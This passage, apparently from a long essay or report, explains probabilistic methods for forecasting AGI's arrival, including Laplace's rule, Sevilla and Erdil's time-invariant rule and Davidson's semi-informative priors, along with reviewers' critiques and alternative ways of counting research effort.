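| One month | 99.2% | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| One day | 99.97% | 99.996% | 12.5% |

The unit used to count trials hardly affects the forecast for 2036. But Davidson notes that the unit stops mattering only after so many failed trials that the rule would already have strongly predicted success. A forecaster can therefore ignore the unit in 2026 only because the rule's earlier predictions were so wrong.

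Sevilla and Erdil (2022) removed the need to choose a unit of time in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. The chief seismologist treats the decade as one trial and calculates a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because their priors differ. Before any observations, the chief's method gave a quiet decade a 1 in 2 chance, while the assistant's gave it 1 in 11.

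Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to treat time as continuous. They suppose that events happen at a constant but unknown rate, and they look for a prior that stays the same whether one measures the rate per day or per century. The only such prior makes the probability of each rate inversely proportional to that rate. After *S* events in *T* years, it gives a probability of (1 + *t*/*T*)^−*S* that nothing happens in the next *t* years. If *S* is zero, this probability is always 100%, which would mean that AGI never arrives. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, and the probability becomes 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For AI in 2026, *T* is 70 years, so the probability of no AGI in the next ten years is 70/80. This leaves a 12.5% chance of AGI, the same as under Gott's rule.

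Sevilla and Erdil reach this formula in two other ways. One is to make Laplace's trials shorter and shorter, as in the table. The other is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. These routes to 12.5% are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. The Solomonoff version uses a prior that falls with the square of the waiting time, the same prior that Caves found behind Gott's numbers. Sevilla and Erdil also note that adding an imaginary success has the same effect as Gott's starting assumption, that an observer is equally likely to look at any moment. Adding half a success instead would lower the chance of AGI within ten years to 6.5%.

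This choice matters less when there are real successes to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and 2030. With only the last three such earthquakes as data, their method gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, their method gives 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60%. The search for AGI has no successes to count, so the imaginary success has a large effect.

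Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is as aggressive as Laplace's. If there was good reason at the start to expect a long wait, the rule is a poor guide until the period of failure is long enough to outweigh that expectation.

### Whether Laplace's figure is too high

In a comment on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that enough time had passed for Laplace's rule to be useful for AGI. Davidson had rejected the rule's 20% chance of AGI by 2036 in favor of a central estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Sempere pointed out that if we rule out AGI before 2028, the rule gives only about a 10% chance by 2036, which is close to Davidson's central estimate. Sempere repeated the calculation with days instead of years, and the answer barely changed.

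Davidson replied that the two numbers depended on different assumptions. The 8% was calculated assuming only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Assuming the same through the end of 2028, as Sempere had roughly done for Laplace's rule, lowers the 8% to about 4% and the top of the range to 9%. Even the 9% relies on a forecast that the inputs to AI research will grow faster than they have in the past, while Laplace's 10% does not. Davidson is right about the comparison, since Laplace's figure is about two and a half times Davidson's whether the forecast starts in 2020 or in 2028.

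Sempere also questioned whether a 50% chance in the first year was so unreasonable, given how optimistic the Dartmouth proposal was. Davidson doubted that the participants would have put the chance that high, and thought they would have been wrong to do so. Davidson had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and even among these the average milestone took more than fifty years. The list also left out many projects that failed. Davidson did accept that the optimism of the time was some reason to start with a higher chance.

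Sempere's objection about double counting is harder to answer. Davidson starts with a low chance because AGI is a highly ambitious goal. But we may consider it so ambitious partly because 65 years of work have not achieved it, and in that case the same failures lower the estimate twice. Davidson replied that AGI would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would let people automate nearly all labour. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice of starting chances, which would make his estimates too low. This is hard to rule out, because anyone who chooses a starting chance for 1956 today already knows what happened next.

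Davidson's strongest reply is that Laplace's rule can give a much lower forecast when it competes with another hypothesis. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule being right. The rule made early success very likely, so every year without AGI would have counted heavily in favour of impossibility. By 2020 they would have been more than 90% sure that AGI was impossible, and would have given it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. If they had started with a 1 in 100 chance for the first year instead of one half, they would have been only 29% sure that it was impossible, and would have given it about a 6% chance of arriving by 2036. Starting with the higher chance therefore produces the lower forecast. A forecaster can keep Laplace's 20% chance of AGI by 2036 only if they gave almost no weight in 1956 to any hypothesis that made a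 long run of failures likely.

### What the rule can be trusted for

Laplace's rule is most useful for limiting what people conclude from the failures alone. After seventy years of failure, the rule still gives about a 12% chance of AGI in the next decade, so those failures don't prove, as some people claim, that AGI cannot arrive by then. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% needs another reason, such as a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely difficult. The 12% is also close to the maximum for this type of calculation. A forecaster who was almost certain in 1956 that the first year of research would succeed, and who then learned from failure as quickly as the rule requires, would now estimate 12.5%, and anyone who started with a lower chance than Laplace's would now be below 12%. Higher estimates need a different assumption, for example that a year of research now counts for more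 than a year in the 1950s.

The rule can also expose overconfidence in the other direction. Shlegeris imagined someone who gives a 50% chance to a nuclear war with China within three years. This person should ask what makes the next three years so different from every other three-year period since the invention of nuclear weapons. Shlegeris said nuclear weapons had existed for eighty years, and the rule then gives a chance of about 4%. An audience member objected that the rule does not prevent foolish forecasts, because people can choose whatever prior gives the answer they want. Shlegeris replied only that, in his experience, people who use the rule tend to be less foolish.

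For AGI within three years, the rule also gives about 4%, or odds of roughly 24 to 1 against. To raise that to an even chance, as Hassabis's forecast of two to three years suggests, a forecaster needs other evidence that is about 24 times as likely if AGI is less than three years away as it would be if AGI is further off. Such evidence would have been hard to find in 1990. AI systems that prove famous conjectures and operate computers might qualify, but a forecaster has to study the systems to judge that. A forecaster who does so has little reason to count the years without AGI, just as Laplace's astronomer, who knows why the sun rises, has little reason to count the mornings.

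## Setting the starting odds from the history of other technologies

Laplace's rule wrongly gives the first year of research an even chance of producing AGI. Davidson's 2021 framework still treats research as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success, but it bases the starting odds on the record of other ambitious projects. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because it uses the general history of technology but no information about what AI researchers have achieved.

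### A rule with adjustable starting odds

A forecaster who uses this rule has to choose two numbers. The first-trial probability, written 1/*G*, is the chance that the first year of work succeeds, as it would have looked before anyone had tried. The number of virtual successes, *v*, fixes how quickly failures lower the estimate, and a smaller *v* makes it fall faster. After *n* failed years, the annual chance of AGI is

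1/(*G* + *n*/*v*)

The formula extends the imaginary observations used to remember Laplace's rule. Laplace's forecaster starts with one imaginary success in two imaginary trials. Davidson's starts with *v* successes in *vG* trials, a success rate of 1/*G*. Each real failure adds a trial but no success, so after *n* failures the rate is *v*/(*vG* + *n*), and dividing top and bottom by *v* gives the formula. When *G* is 2, the formula becomes Laplace's rule if *v* is 1 and Jeffreys's version if *v* is one half.

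When *v* is 1, the median wait at the start is *G* − 1 years, so a forecaster who chose a *G* of 300 in 1956 would have expected an even chance of AGI by 2255. In this case, watching failures also has the same effect as starting with lower odds. Someone who began at 1 in 10 and has watched ten failures holds the same beliefs as someone who began at 1 in 20 and has watched none.

After enough failures, when *n*/*v* is much larger than *G*, the starting odds hardly matter and the rule becomes the Pareto curve behind the Lindy effect, with α equal to *v*. AI research is far from that stage, with a *G* of 300 and only 70 failures, so the starting odds still determine most of the answer.

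Davidson chooses *v* by asking how much a long failure should lower a reasonable person's estimate. Suppose the annual chance of success initially seems to be 1 in 100, and a century passes without success. If the chance really were 1 in 100, this would happen about 37% of the time, so it is only mildly surprising. With a *v* of ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1 in 110, while with a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1 in 1,100. Davidson finds both reactions unreasonable and prefers a *v* between one half, which gives 1 in 300, and 1, which gives 1 in 200. The choice within that range makes little difference when the starting odds are low. With a *G* of 300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, was 4.2% if *v* was 1 and 3.6% if it was one half.

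### Four places to look for the starting odds

The first-trial probability matters much more, and estimating it from AI research would be circular. Davidson therefore looks at four reference classes and judges how informative each is about AGI.

The class he finds most informative is ambitious but feasible goals that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to reach. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists examples. In 1927 biologists had not identified the components of DNA, but by 1957 they understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. Medicine went from folk remedies for infections in 1900 to most of today's classes of antibiotics in 1962. The average time for the whole list is 78 years, which would suggest starting odds for AGI between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50.

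The supplement treats 1 in 50 as the optimistic estimate and argues for a more conservative 1 in 300, because AGI may be harder than anything on the list and may need many separate breakthroughs. Davidson also divides the odds by three because the list leaves out failed projects. He partly defends the list by noting that a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still pursuing the goal, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects. This is only partly reassuring, since alchemists kept trying for centuries. He sets a floor of 1 in 3,000, because anything lower would give AI research less than about a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a hundred years, which he considers overconfident given what other fields have achieved.

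The durations on the list are only loosely comparable to the search for AGI. One entry runs from 1895 to the completion of the standard model of particle physics in 1970, but physicists in 1895 were not trying to complete that model. Another runs from the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945 to three billion internet users, which the computer's builders were not aiming for. The entry for steam covers the 148 years from the first commercial engine to the point when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States, so most of it measures how the invention spread. The search for AGI ends with the first system that qualifies, however few people use it. Timing only the inventions would give shorter waits and higher starting odds.

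Another approach is to check whether similar odds for other technologies would lead to absurd predictions. AGI is one of several transformative technologies scientists are trying to build, and if each had a high annual chance of success, we would have to expect such technologies to arrive constantly. Davidson supposes that there are ten such projects and expects fewer than 0.5 successes per decade. Spread evenly, that is less than a 1 in 200 chance per year for each project, and he sets a looser ceiling of 1 in 100 on the first-trial probability. If he expects fewer than 0.25 successes per decade, the ceiling drops to 1 in 300. The check is sensible in principle, but its result depends on how many projects one counts as transformative, and Davidson places very little weight on the exact numbers.

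People often doubt AGI because the change it would bring seems too large to believe. Davidson quantifies this doubt by asking how often technology has transformed work and society. He assumes that this has happened twice and that its chance in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so modern years count for much more than ancient ones. AGI is only one possible transformation, so its annual chance should be lower than the chance of a transformation of any kind, which gives a ceiling of 1 in 130. Two cases are little evidence for estimating a rate, and he admits that the number of past events comparable to AGI may be zero.

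The best data come from mathematical conjectures, the class that Davidson considers least informative because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This figure also predates 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous conjectures.

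Davidson settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, without using a formula to combine the four classes. If he had to pick one number, he would say about 1 in 300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Putting AGI in the same class as immortality would give far lower starting odds, while comparing it to nuclear physics, where physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built the atom bomb by 1945, would give far higher ones.

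Davidson acknowledges that the judgements are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter and AGI as defined by Davidson would arrive years apart, but a forecaster would probably assign 1 in 300 to both.

### From starting odds to a forecast

The table shows what different starting odds imply if *v* is 1 and the count of years begins in 1956. The last column also includes the failures from 2021 to 2026.

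| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years, as seen from 1956 | Chance by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, given none by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

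Davidson's preferred starting odds therefore imply a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, with a best guess of about 4%. His overall estimate of 8% is higher because it also includes versions of the rule that count researchers' work or computing power instead of calendar years, and both have grown quickly. He gives each of the three ways of counting an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

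These weights change as research continues without producing AGI. He illustrates this with a red button and a fair coin flip whose result is hidden. If the coin landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the coin probably landed tails, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. Similarly, versions of the rule that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020 lose weight because it did not arrive. Someone who began with equal confidence in starting odds of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would have given the highest only 7% of the weight by 2020. Their estimated chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if they had kept the weights equal.

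The overall range of 1% to 18% comes from combining several cautious choices at the low end and several bold ones at the high end. The low end uses a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, gives computing power no weight, and includes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high end uses a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 and gives most of the weight to versions that start counting much later than 1956. For 2100, Davidson's range is 5% to 35%, with a central estimate of about 20%, so his isolated forecaster should have considered it unlikely in 2021 that anyone would build AGI this century.

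### Six more years without AGI

With starting odds of 1 in 300 and one virtual success, the annual chance of AGI was 1 in 364 at the end of 2020, after 64 failures. At the end of 2026, after 70 failures, it is 1 in 370. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, mainly because ten years remain instead of sixteen; the six extra failures account for less than a tenth of a percentage point. The median date for AGI is now 2395.

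The calculation leaves out the progress AI systems made in those six years, while the continued absence of AGI lowers the estimate slightly. The overall estimate behaves similarly. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

He acknowledged this limitation in 2021, but thought it made the framework's forecasts for the next few years too high, because the framework ignored how far the AI systems of the time were from AGI. In 2026 the same omission probably makes its near-term forecasts too low. Recent results give forecasters a good reason to raise the 2.6%, but the framework has no method for deciding by how much.

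Someone who agrees with Greg Brockman that AGI has arrived can use its arrival to compare starting odds. At the end of 2020, the repaired version of Laplace's rule, with starting odds of 1 in 300, implied a 1.6% chance of AGI within six years, while the original rule implied 8.5%. The arrival of AGI in 2026 would therefore favour the original rule by about five to one. Its even chance of success in 1956 would still be absurd, but it would have done better than the repaired version over the period when people were using both.

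### How much the past failures can prove

Someone who now gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must be relying mainly on pessimism that predates the research, rather than on the failures since. If *v* is 1, this person must have started in 1956 with an annual chance of about 1 in 921, which means thinking that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries. Seventy failures have since lowered that annual chance by only 7%, to 1 in 991.

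Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 could justify lowering the chance of AGI by 2036 only to somewhat under 5%. Anyone who gave a much lower estimate was relying on low starting odds or on evidence about AI that the framework leaves out.

This conclusion depends on *v* not being too small. A small *v* represents the belief someone might have had in 1956 that AGI would turn out to be either very easy or nearly hopeless. A few decades of failure would then have ruled out "very easy" and left "nearly hopeless". With starting odds of 1 in 100, reducing *v* from 1 to 0.1 lowers the 2020 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 2%. Davidson rejects such a small value because he sees no reason why AGI had to be either very easy or nearly hopeless.

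Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster gave this a 20% probability in 1956. With starting odds of 1 in 300 if AGI is possible, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. As with Laplace's rule, raising the starting odds too far lowers the forecast, which is 7.9% at 1 in 50 but only 5.9% at 1 in 10. No choice of starting odds gives a forecast much above 8%. With starting odds of 1 in 300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance for the following ten years is 2%.

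Davidson also uses this weight to cover the possibility that AGI is too difficult for anyone to build within a century of trying. That was a reasonable view in 1956, but what AI systems can do in 2026 makes it harder to hold. However, this judgement again relies on evidence that the framework excludes.

### If AGI needs several achievements

The framework assumes that each year of research has the same chance of producing AGI if all the earlier years have failed, but few inventions have worked that way. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried, because they had no theory of electricity and no way to generate a steady current. Humphry Davy made a wire glow at the start of the nineteenth century, and other inventors built a series of fragile or expensive bulbs over the following decades. The search came close to fitting the assumption only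 near the end, when Thomas Edison was testing one plant fibre after another as a filament. A constant chance also implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year, since it can arrive later only if all the earlier years fail.

Davidson tests whether this matters by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Each has its own starting odds and history of failures, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete. If the achievements are independent, the chance that all are complete by a given year is the product of their individual chances.

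To make the comparison fair, he keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, which is what starting odds of 1 in 300 imply for a single achievement. Each requirement then needs starting odds of about 1 in 100 if there are two, or about 1 in 17 if there are ten. Adding requirements makes early success much less likely, as it should, but it makes AGI by 2036 slightly more likely. As seen from 2020, the chance rises from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. If there is no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance for the next ten years is 3.4% with two requirements, compared with 2.6% with one.

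Although it seems odd, adding requirements raises the forecast for two reasons. First, the chance for the first century is fixed, so any probability taken from the 1950s and 1960s has to go to later decades. Second, the calculation assumes only that at least one requirement is still unmet, so the isolated forecaster can't rule out that just one is left.

Davidson finds a similar result when the achievements must come in a fixed order. With ten steps, the annual chance of AGI stays low for longer, but after about fifty years it overtakes the chance under the simple rule, and from then on the two differ by no more than a factor of about two. So assuming a constant chance gives a badly wrong estimate for 1957 but adds little error to a forecast made in 2026, provided the forecaster knows nothing about how many steps remain.

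He suspects, but does not claim to have proved, that other plausible curves would also change his results by less than a factor of two. He accepts that the framework fails if a forecaster has good reason to expect AGI by some deadline. Someone confident that AGI will arrive before 2060 should give it a higher annual chance as 2060 approaches, but under this rule the annual chance can only fall. Demis Hassabis, who forecasts AGI in two to three years, holds a belief of this kind.

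The results are very different if a forecaster claims to know that several requirements are still unmet. In the table, each unmet requirement has Laplace's generous starting odds of 1 in 2 and a start date of 1956, and is assumed to be independent of the others.

| Requirements still unmet | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, if all are still unmet at the end of 2026 | Chance by 2120, as seen from the end of 2020 |
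|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.3% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 8% |

Three requirements are enough to push the chance below 1%, even with odds that were absurdly optimistic in 1956. The failures count against each requirement separately, so each one looks hard after decades without success, and solving three hard, unrelated problems in the same decade would be a coincidence. Solving all three within a century is much more likely, so the chance by 2120 is still 22%.

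This is probably the best argument for turning a long history of failure into a very low forecast, but it relies heavily on the assumption that AGI's requirements are independent of each other. In Davidson's extreme example, AGI originally had 1,000 requirements and researchers have met 997 of them. Anyone who had watched this happen would expect the last three to follow soon. The calculation still gives 0.8%, because under the independence assumption the 997 successes are no evidence about the other three.

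AI systems' abilities seem to improve partly together. Researchers have improved translation, programming and mathematics at once by training larger models on more data, and faster chips help with nearly everything. But abilities can still be uneven. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores much higher on research mathematics than on practical computer work. If three unmet requirements were always met at the same time, they would count as one, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years would be 12.3%. If they were fully independent, it would be 0.2%. The true chance is presumably between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 65, and we can't work out where from the number of years since 1956.

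It is also hard to know that three requirements remain. Someone has to name them and show that current systems lack them, which takes the kind of knowledge that the isolated forecaster does not have. Davidson keeps this calculation out of his main results for that reason. People who use it are making a claim about the state of AI rather than estimating from elapsed time.

### What the reviewers objected to

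The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson reviewed the framework before its publication. Davidson published their reviews with his replies.

Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) starts with a complaint about presentation. Hanson writes that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions and conclusions clear in the abstract and introduction, so that a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest, while in less ideal papers the reader has to search for key assumptions scattered throughout. The published version does begin with a summary and a table of the inputs behind each estimate. But a reader still has to look through four supplementary documents to find the detailed reasons for choosing 1 in 300, the most important choice in the framework.

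Hájek and Strasser objected to the precision of the numbers and to the use of a single probability where several might be reasonable. Davidson largely accepts the point about precision, since he says in the report that only the first significant figure means anything. In his reply, he also defends treating AI research as a series of identical trials because it is a convenient way to generate a curve, and argues that his inputs determine the results much more than the curve's shape does. His experiments with several requirements support that argument, but they all assume that the forecaster knows nothing about how much work is left.

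Halpern called the report the most serious attempt to forecast AGI that he had seen, but said he would not bet money on its conclusions. He thought Davidson's estimate was probably as reasonable as any other if someone had to give a single one. But he doubted that the list of relevant factors was complete. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first, and he suspected that ten smart people could easily think of more. He was also dissatisfied with how the report handled change over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, for example, he thought the forecaster should recalculate everything after each one.

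Halpern's main objection was that a single probability hides how confident the forecaster is. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, though we know much more about the fair one. He would keep a whole set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret, where regret is how much better off one would have been with the best available choice.

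In reply, Davidson gave an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Five views of AGI seem equally reasonable, and only one of them says that it is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so a person who goes by averages will not invest. But a person who wants to limit the worst regret will invest, because investing can turn out worse than the alternative by at most 1, while not investing can turn out worse by 2. Davidson said he began with a single probability because it was the simplest approach, and that comparing ways of making decisions would have required a much more ambitious report. He agreed that his results probably left out unknown factors and offered only one perspective on when AGI would arrive.

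In a later online discussion, a critic described all three reviews as strongly negative. The critic meant that a reader who agreed with them would not follow the recommendation of Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, to use the report to guide decisions. Davidson disagreed about Halpern's review and Hájek and Strasser's, but not about Hanson's. He said the quoted passages criticised the precision of the numbers and the reliance on one probability, but did not claim that the estimate was too high or too low.

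The two sides were partly answering different questions. Halpern's position is roughly that 8% is as reasonable as any other single number, but that nobody should base a decision on a single number. Halpern seems to be right about the second point. But it doesn't support ignoring AGI on the grounds that the estimate is so uncertain, because in Davidson's example Halpern's preferred method is the one that leads to preparing for AGI.

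## When the count starts and what it counts

Since 1956, sponsors have twice cut much of the funding for AI research, and in the past decade they have provided more than ever. A forecaster who treats every calendar year as one trial ignores these changes. To adjust for them, she can move the start date, or count researchers' work or training compute instead of years. At Davidson's preferred starting odds of 1 in 300, a later start date barely changes the forecast, while changing the unit can double or triple it.

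### Seventy uneven years

Early results came quickly and cheaply. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark work of formal logic. In 1963 ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2.2 million for a computing project that included the university's AI group.

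Funding for AI shrank in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and the government then stopped funding most British AI research. In 1974 ARPA, by then called DARPA, cancelled a speech-understanding programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year.

Investors returned to AI in the early 1980s to fund expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many of these ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for AI work. In 1987, cheaper general-purpose computers matched their performance, and the Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. DARPA cut its AI funding again at about the same time. People now call both slumps "AI winters".

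The present boom began with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after less than a week of training on two graphics cards. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the growth in training compute at four to five times a year from 2010 to May 2024. The number of people in the field grew too, but far more slowly. Attendance at the largest AI conferences rose by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, according to one of the sources Davidson collected.

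Training runs then became far bigger with large language models. Davidson estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI also counted 11 models trained with more than 10²³ operations in 2020, and 81 by 2024.

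The most obvious correction to the count, leaving out the AI winters, barely changes the estimate. If we date the winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 and exclude those twelve years, the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2026, rises from 2.6% to 2.7% with starting odds of 1 in 300. With odds of 1 in 100, it rises from 5.6% to 6.0%. The boom matters more, but a count of years gives it no extra weight.

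### Moving the start date

Davidson defines the start date as a time before which the failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of building it afterwards. The table shows the dates he considers. He calculated the middle two columns, and the last column uses the same formula for the end of 2026.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, at odds of 1 in 100 | The same, at odds of 1 in 300 | Chance by 2036, given none by the end of 2026, at odds of 1 in 100 |
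|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 12% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop | 8.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.14% |

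A later start date can raise the estimated chance of AGI only so far. Someone who ignored every failure so far and kept odds of 1 in 100 would still put the chance of AGI arriving in the next ten years at just 9.2%.

The row for 5000 BC mistakenly gives a year of the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year of the twentieth century, though technology advanced far more slowly in the Bronze Age. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. He measures technological progress by growth in French income per person, because France has long records and stayed near the technological frontier. He scales the weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then add only 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth or 139 by technological progress. At odds of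 1 in 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 4% and 5%, compared with 0.22% without the weights.

The 3.3% for 1650 is too low because it leaves out this correction. A corrected figure must be above 4%, since starting in 1650 adds fewer trials than starting in 5000 BC.

Past failures have the same effect on a forecast as lower starting odds, so a forecaster can restate any start date as different odds for 1956. Someone who counts from 2000 at 1 in 100 makes the same forecasts as someone who counts from 1956 at 1 in 56. Someone who starts in 5000 BC at 1 in 100 and weights the years by technological progress reaches 1956 with odds of 1 in 239. Disagreeing about when AI research began therefore amounts to disagreeing about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956.

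The case for starting in 2000 depends on the idea that nobody could have built AGI on weaker computers, which the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop would have disputed. A forecaster could also start in 2012, when neural networks took off, and get a probability of 8.1% for the next ten years. But she would be choosing 2012 because she knows what followed. Few people in 2012 would have set aside the previous 56 years because of one image-recognition contest.

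### Counting researchers' work

Davidson's first alternative to counting each calendar year as a trial is to count each 1% increase in a field's total researcher-years. The next trial then takes 10 researcher-years in a field that has accumulated 1,000, and 10,000 in a field that has accumulated a million.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of trials per year eventually becomes constant, as it is when each trial is a year. The new unit changes the forecast only if AI research has grown unusually fast or slowly. Davidson's benchmark is 4.3% a year, the average growth of research effort in the United States from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over the two decades to 2019.

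At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as roughly 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as roughly 40 more chances. With starting odds of 1 in 300 for a typical year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, compared with about 4% when counting calendar years. Extending the calculation to the end of 2026 gives about 5% for the following ten years, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years.

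The extra trials raise the forecast by less than two and a half times because the faster growth also adds failures. Giving failures more weight, by using half a virtual success instead of one, lowers Davidson's 8% to about 6%. Starting the count in 2000, which removes most of the failures, raises it to 10%.

The data on researchers are poor. Davidson found no source that directly reported how fast their number was growing, and the substitutes he considered ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which gives forecasts between 3.2% and 11%. Two of his sources differ by a factor of nine on the size of the field. One counted 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, while a 2017 study by the Chinese company Tencent put the number of AI researchers at 200,000. The benchmark is also open to dispute. Some individual fields have grown by about 8.6% a year, and if we should expect the same of a field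 like AI, the 8% drops to 5.1%.

Head counts may also become less useful as AI systems take over part of the work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A researcher-year in 2026 may therefore contain much more work than one in 2019, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more.

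### Why a trial is a percentage

Under Davidson's definition, the next doubling of total researcher-years contains the same number of trials as each earlier doubling. It may seem more natural to count every researcher-year as an equal trial, as Gott's rule does when applied to researchers.

His reason comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *L* the number of researchers. The level rises at a rate of

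δ × *L* × *A*^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects present work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Davidson assumes that φ is less than 1. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while technology improved by roughly the same percentage each year. If φ had been 1 or more, the growing workforce would have made that percentage climb.

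Adding up the yearly improvements gives

*A* = *k* × *R*^*m*

where *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far, *k* is a constant and *m* is 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by the same percentage, however large the field already is. If φ is one half, doubling the total research quadruples *A*. If φ is −1, doubling it raises *A* by only about 41%.

To get from technology to AGI, he also assumes that every 1% improvement in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. No data directly support this assumption, but it suits someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs ten times as much progress or ten thousand times as much, and so doesn't want to favour one scale over another.

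Counting every researcher-year equally assumes that returns do not diminish. This requires φ to be exactly 1, or equal absolute improvements in *A* to be equally likely to produce AGI. Davidson rejected this approach because of its forecasts. If research effort grows exponentially, the probability of AGI is concentrated in a few years, perhaps around the fiftieth year of research, with much less around the thirtieth or the seventieth. And after a thousand years of growing effort without success, a forecaster would still be as confident about the coming year as before. Davidson also considered a compromise in which extra researchers bring diminishing returns within a year but each new year starts afresh. He found its forecasts plausible but saw no simple way to derive it from Jones's model.

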